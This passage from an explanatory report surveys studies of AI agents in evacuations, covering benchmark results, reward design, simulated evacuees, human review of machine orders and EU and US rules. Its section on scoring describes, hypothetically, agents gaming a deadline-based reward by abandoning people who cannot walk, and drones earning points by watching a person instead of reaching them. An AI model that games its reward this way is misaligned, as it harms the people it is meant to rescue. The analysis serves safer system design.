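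NIST is working on a multilevel version of Safe Step, its exit-sign model, which also learns by trial and error. Training on one floor doesn't include smoke rising through a stairwell, so a policy trained that way would need to be trained on new fires as well as new floor plans.

A language-model agent needs no training on simulated fires. Its developer has trained it on huge amounts of text, and an operator describes the situation, the goal and the available tools in words. The agent replies with an action, such as closing a road, and receives the result as more text. It can therefore attempt tasks without specific training, but nobody has tuned its choices on thousands of evacuations.

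### A wildfire on the other side of town

In *LLM-Guided Multi-Agent Evacuation Coordination via Episodic Memory and Cognitive Task Analysis*, Sultimov, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated town with 150 evacuees. They trained a PPO policy on fires west of the town, then tested it on fires to the east, with 20 runs for each result. A language-model commander works on top of the learned policy, monitoring the fire and traffic and occasionally giving a broad order, such as a road closure. For comparison, a fixed rule sends everyone over the south bridge if the fire is in the west and the north bridge if it is in the east.

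| Policy | Evacuated, western fire | Evacuated, eastern fire | Killed, eastern fire | Out of time, eastern fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commander | 51.5% | 48.2% | 7.5% | 44.3% |
| Fixed rule | 78.4% | 71.3% | 7.4% | 21.3% |
| Learned policy | 92.6% | 67.1% | 7.6% | 25.3% |
| Language-model commander | 92.7% | 74.2% | 7.4% | 18.4% |
| Language-model commander with memory | Not tested | 82.5% | 7.3% | 10.2% |

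The learned policy did far better than the fixed rule on the fires it was trained on and slightly worse on new ones. It had probably learned which roads worked well during fires to the west, whereas the rule's author had considered fires on both sides of town. Without memory, the language-model commander beat the fixed rule by only three percentage points. That difference could be chance, since each policy's results typically varied by six or seven points from run to run.

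Memory made a clearer difference. After each training run, the system stored a summary of the fire and congestion, the commander's strategy and how many people got out. During an eastern fire, it retrieved the most similar past runs, and the commander favoured strategies that had worked in them. All the stored runs were of western fires, so the memory held no solutions for eastern ones. But the researchers did not give the same memory to a simpler program, so the improvement may be only partly due to the language model. They also do not name the model, which makes it hard to guess what a newer one would add.

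The death rate stayed near 7% under every policy. All deaths occurred within the first seven time steps, and at least half occurred at the very start, before any commander could help. Ignoring the fire raised the death rate only from 7.1% to 7.3%, and making the fire spread 16 times as fast changed it by at most 1.4 percentage points. The rate therefore depends mainly on how many people start beside the fire.

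The benchmark in effect tests traffic control. A better commander leaves fewer people on the road when time runs out (about 15 of the 150 with memory, down from about 28), but the simulation ends without showing whether the fire would have caught them. The results also can't show that a policy is safe, because one that sent cars towards the fire might have almost the same death rate as one that sent them away. Sultimov and colleagues suggest that a richer fire model, for example with delayed ignition, might make deaths depend more on the policy.

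### Where long plans go wrong

Before an agent can choose a route after a disaster, it has to find out which roads are open. Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Respond to Disasters?*, tested 13 language models on this kind of work. Their benchmark, DORA, has 515 tasks based on 45 real disasters. It includes 108 tools for jobs such as marking damaged roads on a satellite image. In one task, a kindergarten has collapsed in an earthquake in Japan, and the agent must find the shortest route along undamaged roads from there to a hospital or clinic. It has to detect the damage, turn the intact roads into a network, look up hospitals and clinics, and compare the routes.

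Experts wrote a correct sequence of tool calls for every task. These sequences scored only 80.5% because the image tools make mistakes. The best agent, using Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored 53.7%. The leading agents came within 7 percentage points of the expert sequences on tasks that needed two or three calls, but fell 56 points behind on tasks that needed 11 or more. The expert sequences scored higher on the long tasks than on the short ones, so tool errors did not cause the gap to widen.

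Errors compound when a task requires several tool calls. If an agent gets each call right 95% of the time and one mistake spoils the answer, it will complete 86% of three-call tasks and 54% of twelve-call tasks. In DORA, the most common mistake was giving a tool the wrong earlier result (38.5% of errors). For example, an agent that searched the network of all roads instead of only the undamaged ones could return a plausible route that includes damaged roads. Telling three of the models which tools to use, and in what order, raised their scores by only 1 to 4 points because they still had to choose the inputs.

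In *DisasterBench*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 233 planning tasks and 26 tools, and marked a plan correct only if every tool, input and link matched the expert plan. They looked for the first mistake in each failed plan, since later mistakes may only be consequences of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 73.4%. It was nearly perfect on one-step plans but got only 53% to 61% of four-step plans right, depending on how it planned.

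Under four of the five planning methods, the first error in 50% to 58% of failed plans was choosing the wrong tool, and in 29% to 35% it was giving the right tool the wrong inputs. Many of the tools are easy to confuse, such as one that detects objects in fog and another that detects them in low light. Reasoning step by step before writing the plan helped 12 of the 14 models, but it cut DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 57.9% to 36.1%, apparently because the free-form reasoning interfered with the plan's strict format.

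The two sets of scores are not comparable because DORA accepts any number within 20% of the correct one, while DisasterBench can fail a reasonable plan that differs from the experts'. Both benchmarks date from May 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so current agents would probably score higher. They may still lose accuracy as plans get longer, which is worth checking before anyone relies on them. Ordinary software can catch some of these errors, for example by rejecting any route that uses a road marked as blocked.

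### Choosing an exit

Some of the simplest tests ask only for the way out. Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, gave language models maps made of text characters and asked them to draw a path to a goal without crossing obstacles. On one map, some squares were unknown and every path crossed at least one of them. A model could assume that unknown squares were passable and cross one, or assume that they were blocked and state that no path existed. In a separate task, the models read a description of a building fire and chose one of four directions. A harder version added that the person's important thesis materials were elsewhere in the building. The researchers ran each test 100 times per model:

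| Model | Hard map, fully known | Map with a goal behind unknown squares | Fire, simple description | Fire, with thesis materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 56% | 100% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 46% |

When the description mentioned the thesis materials, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the person to the professor's office in 32 of 100 runs. In another run, it chose a server room that was listed as a possible answer but not mentioned in the description. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit every time, so an upgrade can make an agent worse at a task it used to do safely.

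GPT-5 did best on the maps. On the map with the unreachable goal, it correctly answered in 27% of runs that no path existed under its assumption. Its seven failures included diagonal moves, which the instructions had forbidden and which can take a sensible-looking path through the corner of a wall.

A model's skill with maps did not predict its choice of exit. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every run on the harder maps but almost never sent anyone back to retrieve a thesis. An agent that guides people needs both abilities, and averaging their scores could hide a dangerous weakness in one of them.

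Each result comes from repeating a single prompt. GPT-5's 100 correct answers show that it was consistent on that wording, but a different distraction might still mislead it. All five models are now old, and newer ones might well pass the same tests.

### Rescues in simulated house fires

Zu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FireGround*, published in November, tested newer models in a harder setting. Their simulated fires keep burning while a model thinks, and people lose health faster the longer they are near the flames and the closer they are. In the hardest task, four firefighting robots have 300 seconds to find people, lead them out and put out fires. Zu and colleagues used six scenarios and ran each three times. They also had three teams of four human volunteers do the task. The table gives the results when the robots' controllers saw only camera images:

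| Controller | People evacuated | Health protected | Property saved | Home explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 58% | 49% | 42% | 71% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 67% | 38% | 32% | 77% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28% | 26% | 24% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25% | 18% | 16% | 69% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17% | 23% | 27% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash S2 | 0% | 9% | 13% | 81% |

GPT-6.1 Terra evacuated more people than the human teams did but protected less of their health. DeepSeek's robots explored the most but evacuated nobody. Exploring is useful only if it changes the robots' actions in time. A county faces the same tradeoff when it waits for a drone's report.

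Much of the difficulty was in interpreting the images. When the simulator instead supplied a list of the objects and people in each robot's view, GPT-6.1 Terra evacuated 86% of people and GPT-6 Luna 53%. Terra saved 40% of property and Luna 41%, so comparing them on property alone would have missed the difference in evacuations.

Letting robots message each other lowered the share of health protected in three of four comparisons on this task and barely raised it in the fourth. The robots may have spent time reacting to messages that did not concern them, though the experiment does not establish the cause.

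The comparison with people is rough because there were only three teams and the volunteers worked through a simulator. None of the five models is its developer's strongest, so language models can probably now do better than the table shows.

### A score that rewards leaving people behind

A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns to maximize its score, so a badly chosen objective can make it dangerous even when training goes perfectly. Many evacuation studies score the share of people who get out by a time limit. Suppose a fire will reach a village in 90 minutes and the score counts only people who are out within 60 minutes. Forty residents can walk to safety in 80 minutes, and the only bus can collect the ten who cannot walk and drive them out in 70. This plan would get everyone out before the fire arrives, but it would score zero because no one would be out within 60 minutes.

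| Plan | Score at 60 minutes | Deaths when the fire arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The bus takes the 40 who can walk, in trips that end at 60 minutes | 80% | 10 |
| The bus collects the ten who cannot walk, and the others leave on foot | 0% | 0 |

An agent trained on this score would learn the first plan, which leaves the ten behind, and more training would only reinforce that choice. Extending the limit to 90 minutes would fix this example, because the second plan would then score 100%, but to set the right limit, the designer has to know when the danger will arrive. It is safer to run each simulation until the danger has passed and count the deaths and injuries.

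The wildfire commander's evacuation rate has the same weakness. It counts someone stuck in traffic at the deadline and someone killed by the fire as equal failures, so training an agent only to raise that rate would not teach it to prefer one outcome to the other.

Rewarding partial progress can also teach an agent the wrong behavior. In the two-drone simulation, each step with the person in view of both drones earns 2 points divided by the low drone's top speed, while reaching the person earns 10 points once. Future points lose 1% of their value per step. If reaching the person ends the run, waiting one step reduces the value of that reward by about 0.1 points but earns more than that if the low drone's top speed is below 20 squares a step. The drones could then score higher by watching the person instead of helping. Another term in the reward depends on the time elapsed and may prevent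 this. The trained drones usually reached people about five steps after first seeing them, so they do not seem to have learned to wait.

Safe Step's objective is to minimize the dose of toxic gas along a route. It has no deadline, so it gives no reason to give up on slow people. The calculation still requires each person's walking speed, because the safest route for someone who crosses a corridor in ten seconds may not be the safest for someone who takes a minute.

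### Keeping an agent within stated limits

Designers can also take the most important outcomes out of the score and state them as requirements. Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues (2026), in *FormIDEAble*, do this for a robot that finds someone who has fallen during an evacuation. The robot can ask a nearby survivor to help or call one of a few professional rescuers. Their software, FormIDEAble, builds a small model of the choice, including how long each action takes, what it costs and how likely the survivor is to agree. It then looks for the strategy that solves

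minimise E[cost] subject to P(G within B) ≥ p

E[cost] is the expected cost, such as the use of scarce rescuers. G is the required outcome, B is a limit such as a response time, and p is the lowest acceptable probability of achieving G within that limit.

Suppose the fallen person must have at least a 90% chance of getting help within five minutes. A rescuer has a 95% chance of arriving in time. A survivor has an 80% chance of agreeing and helping in time, and a refusal would leave too little time to call a rescuer. Only calling the rescuer meets the requirement, so the robot does that no matter how much less it would cost to ask the survivor.

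The guarantee depends on the model being right. If the software estimated a 92% chance that the survivor would help, the robot would ask the survivor. But if the true chance were 75%, a quarter of the people who fell would wait too long, even though the calculation showed that the requirement was met. FormIDEAble gets this probability from a predictor that estimates whether a survivor feels part of the same group as the person who fell. The researchers trained the predictor on 100 runs of the simulator they later used for testing, so real crowds could differ from those runs much more than the test runs did.

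Even in that simulator, the guarantee sometimes failed. Across varied crowds, FormIDEAble was wrong in about 7% of the cases where it predicted help within the tightest time limit, and in 1% or less for looser limits. The software also estimates the probability of meeting a requirement by sampling simulated runs, which is weaker than a proof covering every possible run.

The simulations still showed benefits. With 800 evacuees and nine rescuers, FormIDEAble cleared the building about as fast as a robot that always called a rescuer, and made fewer calls. In another test, a survivor could help only one of two people first, one of whom was a child. Making the child's priority a requirement substantially raised the child's chance of being helped first and made the rescue slightly longer, whereas only minimising time did not consistently improve that chance. Officials still have to decide whether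 children should come first, but if they decide so, setting a requirement is more dependable than relying on a general score to produce that result.

The software needed less than half a second on average for decisions involving one or two people, and about 2.25 seconds for the most complex cases, with five survivors and five people needing rescue. It would be too slow to plan for a town without a much simpler model. Designers also have to specify what the agent should do when no action meets the requirement, for instance because every rescuer is busy. A sensible default is to take the action most likely to succeed and alert a person at once.

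### Do simulated evacuees behave like people?

Every simulated evacuation depends on how its evacuees behave. In the two-drone simulation, a person far from safety who can see the fire settles at a panic level of about 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale. At that level, 60% of their movement follows an imagined crowd and 40% is toward safety. Real evacuees rarely panic, as Lindell and Perry noted, so the simulation probably exaggerates how much time a drone would save.

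Language models could make simulated evacuees less crude. In *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one to control simulated pedestrians in a public square where there was an armed attacker. Each pedestrian had a personality, a memory and a private map of what they had seen. They chose to move in 99.8% of decisions, and after seeing the attacker or an injured person, they judged the situation dangerous 99.6% of the time. But their instructions described either sight as strong evidence of danger, so the 99.6% figure mainly shows that the model followed them.

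Pedestrians who knew of a usable exit escaped in 89.5% of cases, while those who did not escaped in 1.05%. This result is plausible but partly built into the simulation, which lets pedestrians walk only across ground they have already seen. Personality made more difference when pedestrians had to rely on memory. The share of decisions that combined high urgency with an indirect route ranged from 11% to 34%, depending on the mix of personalities. An anxious personality changed both the description given to the model and a separate fear score, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the description.

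Running from an attacker is also different from leaving home because of a distant wildfire, when people often delay. Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues tried to include such delays in *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026). Their simulated evacuees, which run on GPT-4.1 mini, can ignore an alert, go home for a pet or gather their dependants before leaving.

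The researchers checked the model's behaviour by comparing two simulated evacuees near a fire that did not spread. The one described as risk-averse kept further from the fire than the one described as risk-prone. This confirms that the model's behaviour matches its description, but a real cautious person might behave differently from both simulated evacuees. A separate test of computing demands used at most five evacuees, far too few to reproduce a traffic jam.

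Mendoza and colleagues point out that no step-by-step record exists of real evacuees' decisions. Researchers have only surveys taken afterwards and data on how whole populations moved. Mendoza's team plans to compare simulated departure times and congestion with those records, and to put their simulated evacuees through a route-choice experiment that people have already taken. A good match would be encouraging, but two models can produce the same departure times for different reasons. People might delay leaving in one model because they are waiting for their families, and in the other because they doubt the message. A clearer evacuation order would speed up only the people who doubt the message. If real evacuees were waiting for their families, an agent that had practised on the second model would expect too much from rewriting the order.

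An agent trained on evacuees who leave at once would also tend to give its orders too late, because it would not allow for pre-movement time.

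## Dividing the decision between people and machines

How much authority a machine should have depends on how soon the danger will arrive and how well people can check the machine's work. Agents can choose the wrong exit or lose track of a long plan. Having an official approve each order can guard against these errors, but approval takes time, and officials make mistakes too.

### Three levels of authority

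A machine can recommend an action and wait for a person to decide. It can announce an action and carry it out after a set time unless a person stops it. Or it can act at once, under rules people set in advance.

| Arrangement | Time before the danger arrives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | Many hours or days | Evacuating a coast before a hurricane |
| The machine acts unless a person stops it | Minutes to a few hours | Warning the zones next to a wildfire |
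| The machine acts alone | Seconds | Sending an earthquake alert or braking a train |

USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning* (2019) describes a magnitude 8 earthquake that starts on the northern San Andreas fault and breaks south towards San Francisco. Even if the warning system had no delays, people in the city would get only 8 seconds' warning if they wanted alerts just for damaging shaking, but could get 48 seconds if they accepted alerts for light shaking. A duty officer who took ten seconds to approve the alert would use up all of the 8-second warning and about a fifth of the 48-second one.

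Automatic train braking has the same problem. Suppose a train is travelling at 30 metres a second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre a second every second. With 48 seconds' warning, automatic braking would stop the train with 18 seconds to spare. If a dispatcher took 30 seconds to approve the braking, the train would still be moving at 12 metres a second when the shaking arrived. With 8 seconds' warning, automatic braking would slow the train to 22 metres a second, removing almost half its energy, but the dispatcher would still be deciding when the shaking arrived. A needless stop usually only makes passengers late, so the dispatcher could prevent little harm by reviewing it. People have to check the braking rule before the earthquake, because acting fast doesn't make up for a bad estimate, as Google's alerts in Turkey showed.

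Before a hurricane, a ten-minute review by officials takes about 0.3% of a 48-hour lead time. A needless order can cost tens of millions of dollars, and officials can reconsider a rejected recommendation when the next forecast arrives. The machine should therefore advise while officials decide. Falconer reported that US fire officials also keep this arrangement for now.

The middle arrangement, in which software acts unless a person stops it, suits actions that do little harm if they prove unnecessary. For example, software could tell a duty officer that it will warn the zones next to a fire in three minutes unless the officer stops it. The warning would then go out even if the officer was busy or asleep. But if several proposals arrived at once, the officer might not read them all, and the software would in effect be acting alone.

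A single system can use all three arrangements. It might launch a drone by itself, send a warning unless someone stops it, and only recommend an evacuation order.

### When approval saves lives

Suppose a machine gives 100 evacuation orders, of which 40 are right and 60 are wrong. As in the town with the 3% threshold, a wrong order causes 0.3 expected deaths and a right one saves 9.7 lives after subtracting the deaths from evacuating. The danger moves quickly, so each minute of delay costs 0.05 lives when it is real. The table compares two people who could review the orders:

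| | Slow reviewer | Fast reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Time per order | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Wrong orders stopped | 42 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Right orders stopped | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Lives saved by stopping wrong orders | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Lives lost by stopping right orders | 19.4 | 0 |
| Lives lost through delay | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| **Overall effect** | **25.8 lives lost** | **10.6 lives saved** |

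The slow reviewer stops 70% of wrong orders and 5% of right ones. Stopping one right order causes as many deaths as letting through about 32 wrong ones. Even if the delay did no harm, the reviewer would save 12.6 lives by stopping wrong orders and lose 19.4 by stopping right ones.

The fast reviewer also has little room for error. Stopping more than about one correct evacuation order in 36 would cancel out the benefit of review. Even if this reviewer stopped no correct orders, approval would no longer be worthwhile if it took more than 6.3 minutes.

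More generally, approval saves lives when

(1 − q)aC > q[bS + (1 − b)tk]

Here q is the share of the machine's orders that are right, a is the share of wrong orders the reviewer stops, and b is the share of right orders the reviewer stops. C is the expected number of deaths from a wrong order, S is the number of lives a right order saves, t is the review time in minutes, and k is the number of lives lost per minute of delay.

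With these figures, the slow reviewer saves lives only if fewer than 18% of the machine's orders are right, and the fast reviewer only if fewer than 81% are. In the earlier example of 1,000 occasions, only 7.5% of the orders given at the 3% threshold were right. If the slow reviewer could judge those orders equally well, requiring approval would save about 12 lives per 100 orders. A careful reviewer therefore helps more when the machine gives many false alarms than when it is usually right.

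The calculation leaves out the dangers that people catch and the machine misses. If a person finds one in time, an order saves 9.7 lives, so the slow reviewer could make up for the losses by finding three such dangers for every 100 machine orders. The reviewer might also improve an order, for instance by sending a bus to people without cars.

People can look for dangers the machine has missed without delaying its orders. It is usually better to have one person quickly check each order and another watch for dangers the machine has not reported. The second person needs independent information, such as radio reports and calls from residents. Watching a machine that usually works is hard. In its discussion of simulated air traffic control, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* notes that people may fail to step in at all when automation misses a conflict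 between two aircraft.

### How well people check machines

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from ambulance dispatchers, who also must decide quickly from incomplete reports. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 occasions in Sweden when several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. On about half of these occasions, chosen at random, software marked the patient it rated most at risk. The researchers then checked the dispatchers' choices against patients' vital signs, mostly recorded by ambulance crews.

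| How the patient was chosen | Choices that were correct |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the software's advice | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the software's advice | 68.3% |
| Always following the software | 72.2% |

The dispatchers followed the advice 80.9% of the time, and their overrides led to about 26 fewer correct choices in 660. The software also showed whether its confidence was high or low. High-confidence advice would have been right 78.5% of the time and low-confidence advice 67.4%, but the dispatchers followed both about equally often.

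The median time from requesting a comparison to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the software's advice and 202 seconds without it. But the improvement in accuracy was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned the comparison with always following the software. In their review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) judged the trial to have a high risk of bias and found only two randomised trials among 18 studies of AI in emergency dispatch.

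The older trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), tested software in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers could ignore the alerts. They recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests when they saw alerts and 90.5% when the researchers hid the alerts, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had acted on every alert they saw, they would have caught the 22 arrests they missed.

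The dispatchers had reason to be sceptical, as about 82% of the alerts were false. Across all the calls the software processed, acting on every alert would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. Emergency services may consider that worthwhile, but they would have to tell dispatchers so in advance, because a dispatcher who judges each alert separately will tend to ignore alerts that are usually wrong.

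In these trials, dispatchers relied on software too little. Automation bias is the opposite error, in which people accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

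*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower rate of automation bias among medical experts estimating the percentage of tumour cells in images. After seeing the AI's advice, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong one in 29. The 7% is a share of all assessments, whether the advice was right or wrong, while the radiologists' results above cover only wrong suggestions. Time pressure did not change how often the experts were misled, but it made their errors larger. A rushed evacuation official might likewise approve a zone boundary further from the correct one.

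Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker bias, or none, when experts worked on realistic tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that did find the bias had used paid online volunteers with little reason to check the advice. But experts can still be badly misled, as the radiologists were, especially after they have come to trust a machine.

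High stakes may make people more sceptical of a machine's advice. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of a study that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI targeting system. Participants tended to distrust its advice, especially when an attack might cause heavy collateral damage, but explanations reduced their distrust. Targeting and evacuation differ in many ways, but an official might similarly hesitate to follow a machine's advice to move 100,000 people.

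Training and interface design could reduce both errors. Michael Horowitz, a former US defence official, told Defense One (2026) that a study of West Point cadets suggested training against automation bias could work. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medical services, cites evidence that people rely more on AI when they have little time to look at a case before seeing its advice, and are less likely to follow that advice blindly when they have enough time after seeing it. An evacuation system could therefore show the reviewer the fire reports and map first, and its recommendation a few seconds later.

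The study also describes a simulation in which paramedics under stress still completed well-rehearsed checklists but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. A reviewer with one minute should therefore have a short, practised checklist, with items such as the fire's position, the zones and the open roads to confirm. Rejecting an order should be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

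### Who may raise an alarm and who may call it off

One proposal is to let machines raise alarms but let only people cancel them. The main argument is that missing a danger usually does far more harm than giving a false alarm. A machine can also wrongly conclude that a danger has passed because it has lost the sensors that were detecting it.

Calling off an order also requires stronger evidence than deciding not to give one. Suppose the town is halfway through its evacuation, and turning back would avoid half of the 0.3 deaths expected from evacuating. If people go home and the fire arrives, ten die on average. Cancelling saves lives only if the probability that the fire arrives is below 0.15 ÷ 10, or 1.5%, which is half the threshold for giving the order. An agent that used 3% for both decisions would send people home too readily and might keep reversing its order as its estimate moved around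 3%.

But if machines raise alarms freely, people may miss or ignore the important ones. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* reports that a large number of alarms, particularly false ones, makes it harder for nuclear power plant operators to recognise the critical ones. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both the more and the less reliable warning sounds in an experiment that included false alarms. Other driving studies differ on how much false alarms reduce people's responses, so an emergency service would have to measure the effect on its own staff.

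An alarm is also not always the safer choice. Moving the residents of the care home described earlier was dangerous in itself, and some might already be in an ambulance by the time anyone cancelled the order. A machine should therefore not be able to order them out just because people can cancel the order later.

A ban on machine cancellations would also slow the correction of technical errors. After the Kenneth Fire alert went to all of Los Angeles County, people waited about 20 minutes for a correction. If software finds within seconds that it has sent an alert to the wrong area, it should correct the alert at once and keep it in force where the danger is. A person should decide whether to cancel an alert because the danger seems to have passed. That person needs a deputy so that residents don't spend an extra night away from home while officials try to reach someone.

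### When communications fail

An agent that cannot reach its reviewer needs a default decision. If it carried out all 100 orders in the earlier example without review, the 40 right ones would save 388 lives and the 60 wrong ones would cause 18 deaths, so silence from the reviewer should count as approval. If only two of the 100 orders were right, carrying them all out would save 19.4 lives and cause 29.4 deaths, so silence should count as refusal. The default should therefore depend on the decision threshold. Before acting, the agent must also allow for any data it lost in the failure that cut it off from the reviewer.

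The agent also needs a rule for how long to wait. In the example, each extra minute causes two more deaths per 100 orders, while a reply from the fast reviewer would prevent 12.6. Waiting another minute is worthwhile only if the chance of a reply in that minute is above 2 ÷ 12.6, or about 16%. If the agent detects that the connection is down, it should act at once.

The machine can also fail. In the Copenhagen trial, the software did not process about a quarter of emergency calls because it was down. When no alert appeared, dispatchers could not tell whether it had found nothing or had stopped working. An evacuation system should display when it last received data and tell staff as soon as it stops working, so that they return to their ordinary procedures.

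Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision and have fallback procedures for interruptions and low-confidence predictions. This is reasonable when a dispatcher is already on the call, but it does not settle what a machine should do when the only person with authority cannot be reached.

The connection to the public may fail at the same time. Los Angeles County's (2025) summary of a review of the January 2025 fires lists poor mobile coverage, power cuts at phone masts, fallen lines and heavy smoke as possible reasons some residents received no alerts. First responders also struggled to share information because of unreliable mobile connections and separate computer systems. The default plan therefore cannot rely on phones alone. If the agent cannot confirm that an order has reached a zone, it should treat the people there as unwarned.

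### What EU and US law require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include software that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police, firefighters and medical aid. The list also includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

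Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, so a machine that has to act within seconds may be able to do so without waiting for approval.

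The Act is in force, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, but amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. The rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. In December 2026, a European dispatch centre's software therefore does not yet have to meet Article 14.

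The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component but left Article 14 unchanged. The definition now covers components that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that only makes a service more efficient or convenient does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. Providers and users of AI systems must support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not the system is high-risk.

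Annex III of the EU AI Act does not list public evacuation orders, so an agent that only recommends or issues them does not clearly fall under the high-risk rules, although an error could kill many people. If the agent also decided where to send fire crews, or controlled traffic signals as a safety component, those functions would fall under Annex III. An authority could voluntarily apply the human oversight requirements in Article 14 to the whole system, which would be simpler than separating its functions during a fire.

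US federal rules use a broader definition but bind fewer organisations. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to federal agencies, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI is presumed to be high-impact when used for safety-critical functions of emergency services, fire safety systems in buildings or traffic control.

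| Use of AI | EU high-risk list | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking emergency calls or sending fire crews | Named | Presumed high-impact when a federal agency uses it |
| Controlling traffic during an evacuation | Included if it is a safety component | Presumed high-impact when a federal agency uses it |
| Recommending or issuing a public evacuation order | Not named | Likely to be high-impact for a federal agency, but the rules do not bind states or counties |

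State and local authorities issue most US evacuation orders, so the memorandum does not govern most decisions to evacuate a town. It would apply if a federal agency used AI as a principal basis for evacuating its own buildings or land.

Agencies must test a high-impact system before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. The memorandum gave them until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using a system that does not comply unless they have a waiver. Like Article 14, the memorandum allows some automatic action. According to a footnote, human approval is impractical when a safety mechanism has to act immediately, but agencies must still decide how to oversee the system and who is accountable for it.

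Under the memorandum, a system can also be high-impact even if a person approves its output, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by adding an approver. A named person must sign to accept the risk before the agency deploys the system. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility for automatic alerts, where the important decisions are what threshold to set and whether to let the machine act. Someone who has ten seconds to approve an order cannot fairly take all the blame for it. Lee and colleagues also recommend recording the machine's outputs, people's overrides and the final decisions, which would let investigators see who or what made an error.

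### Unclear authority in Los Angeles County

After the January 2025 fires, Los Angeles County's supervisors commissioned a review from the consulting firm McChrystal Group. *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found a series of weaknesses rather than a single point of failure, including unclear and contradictory policies on who could decide on evacuation warnings and orders. Officials issued 90 warnings and 119 orders for the Palisades and Eaton fires under these policies.

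According to the Associated Press article *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025), the review linked delayed warnings to outdated alert policies and a lack of resources. The county's Office of Emergency Management had only 37 full-time employees, and the sheriff's department had more than 900 vacancies. With so many problems at once, any particular delay is hard to attribute to unclear authority alone.

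When officials are unsure who has the authority to order an evacuation, automating part of the process could make the confusion worse. Suppose a fire commander and a sheriff each think the other has the final say, and a new system sends its recommendations to the commander. The commander does not reply, expecting the sheriff to decide. If the system acts unless someone stops it, it will issue an order that no official chose to give. If it waits for approval, nobody will receive an order. In both cases, the outcome depends on a programmer's choices about who receives the recommendations and what the system does without a reply, because the county never settled who has the final say.

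McChrystal Group recommended updating the county code and formalising every part of the evacuation process. Before adding a machine, a county should at least specify which person can approve an order in each area, who their deputy is, how long they have to answer, what happens if they don't, and who can cancel the order. It can test these rules without software by giving fire, police and emergency management staff the same map of a fire at 2:18 in the morning and asking each of them separately who decides whether the next zone should leave. If they name different people, the county is not ready to automate the decision.

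## Testing a system before use and judging its decisions afterwards

Once a county has settled who decides, it has to find out whether an agent's advice is good. It can test the agent on past emergencies first, where a bad order harms nobody, and move to real ones if the results are good enough. Officials should write down in advance which results would stop the process, because after a year of work they may be tempted to explain away a bad one.

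### From replay to real authority

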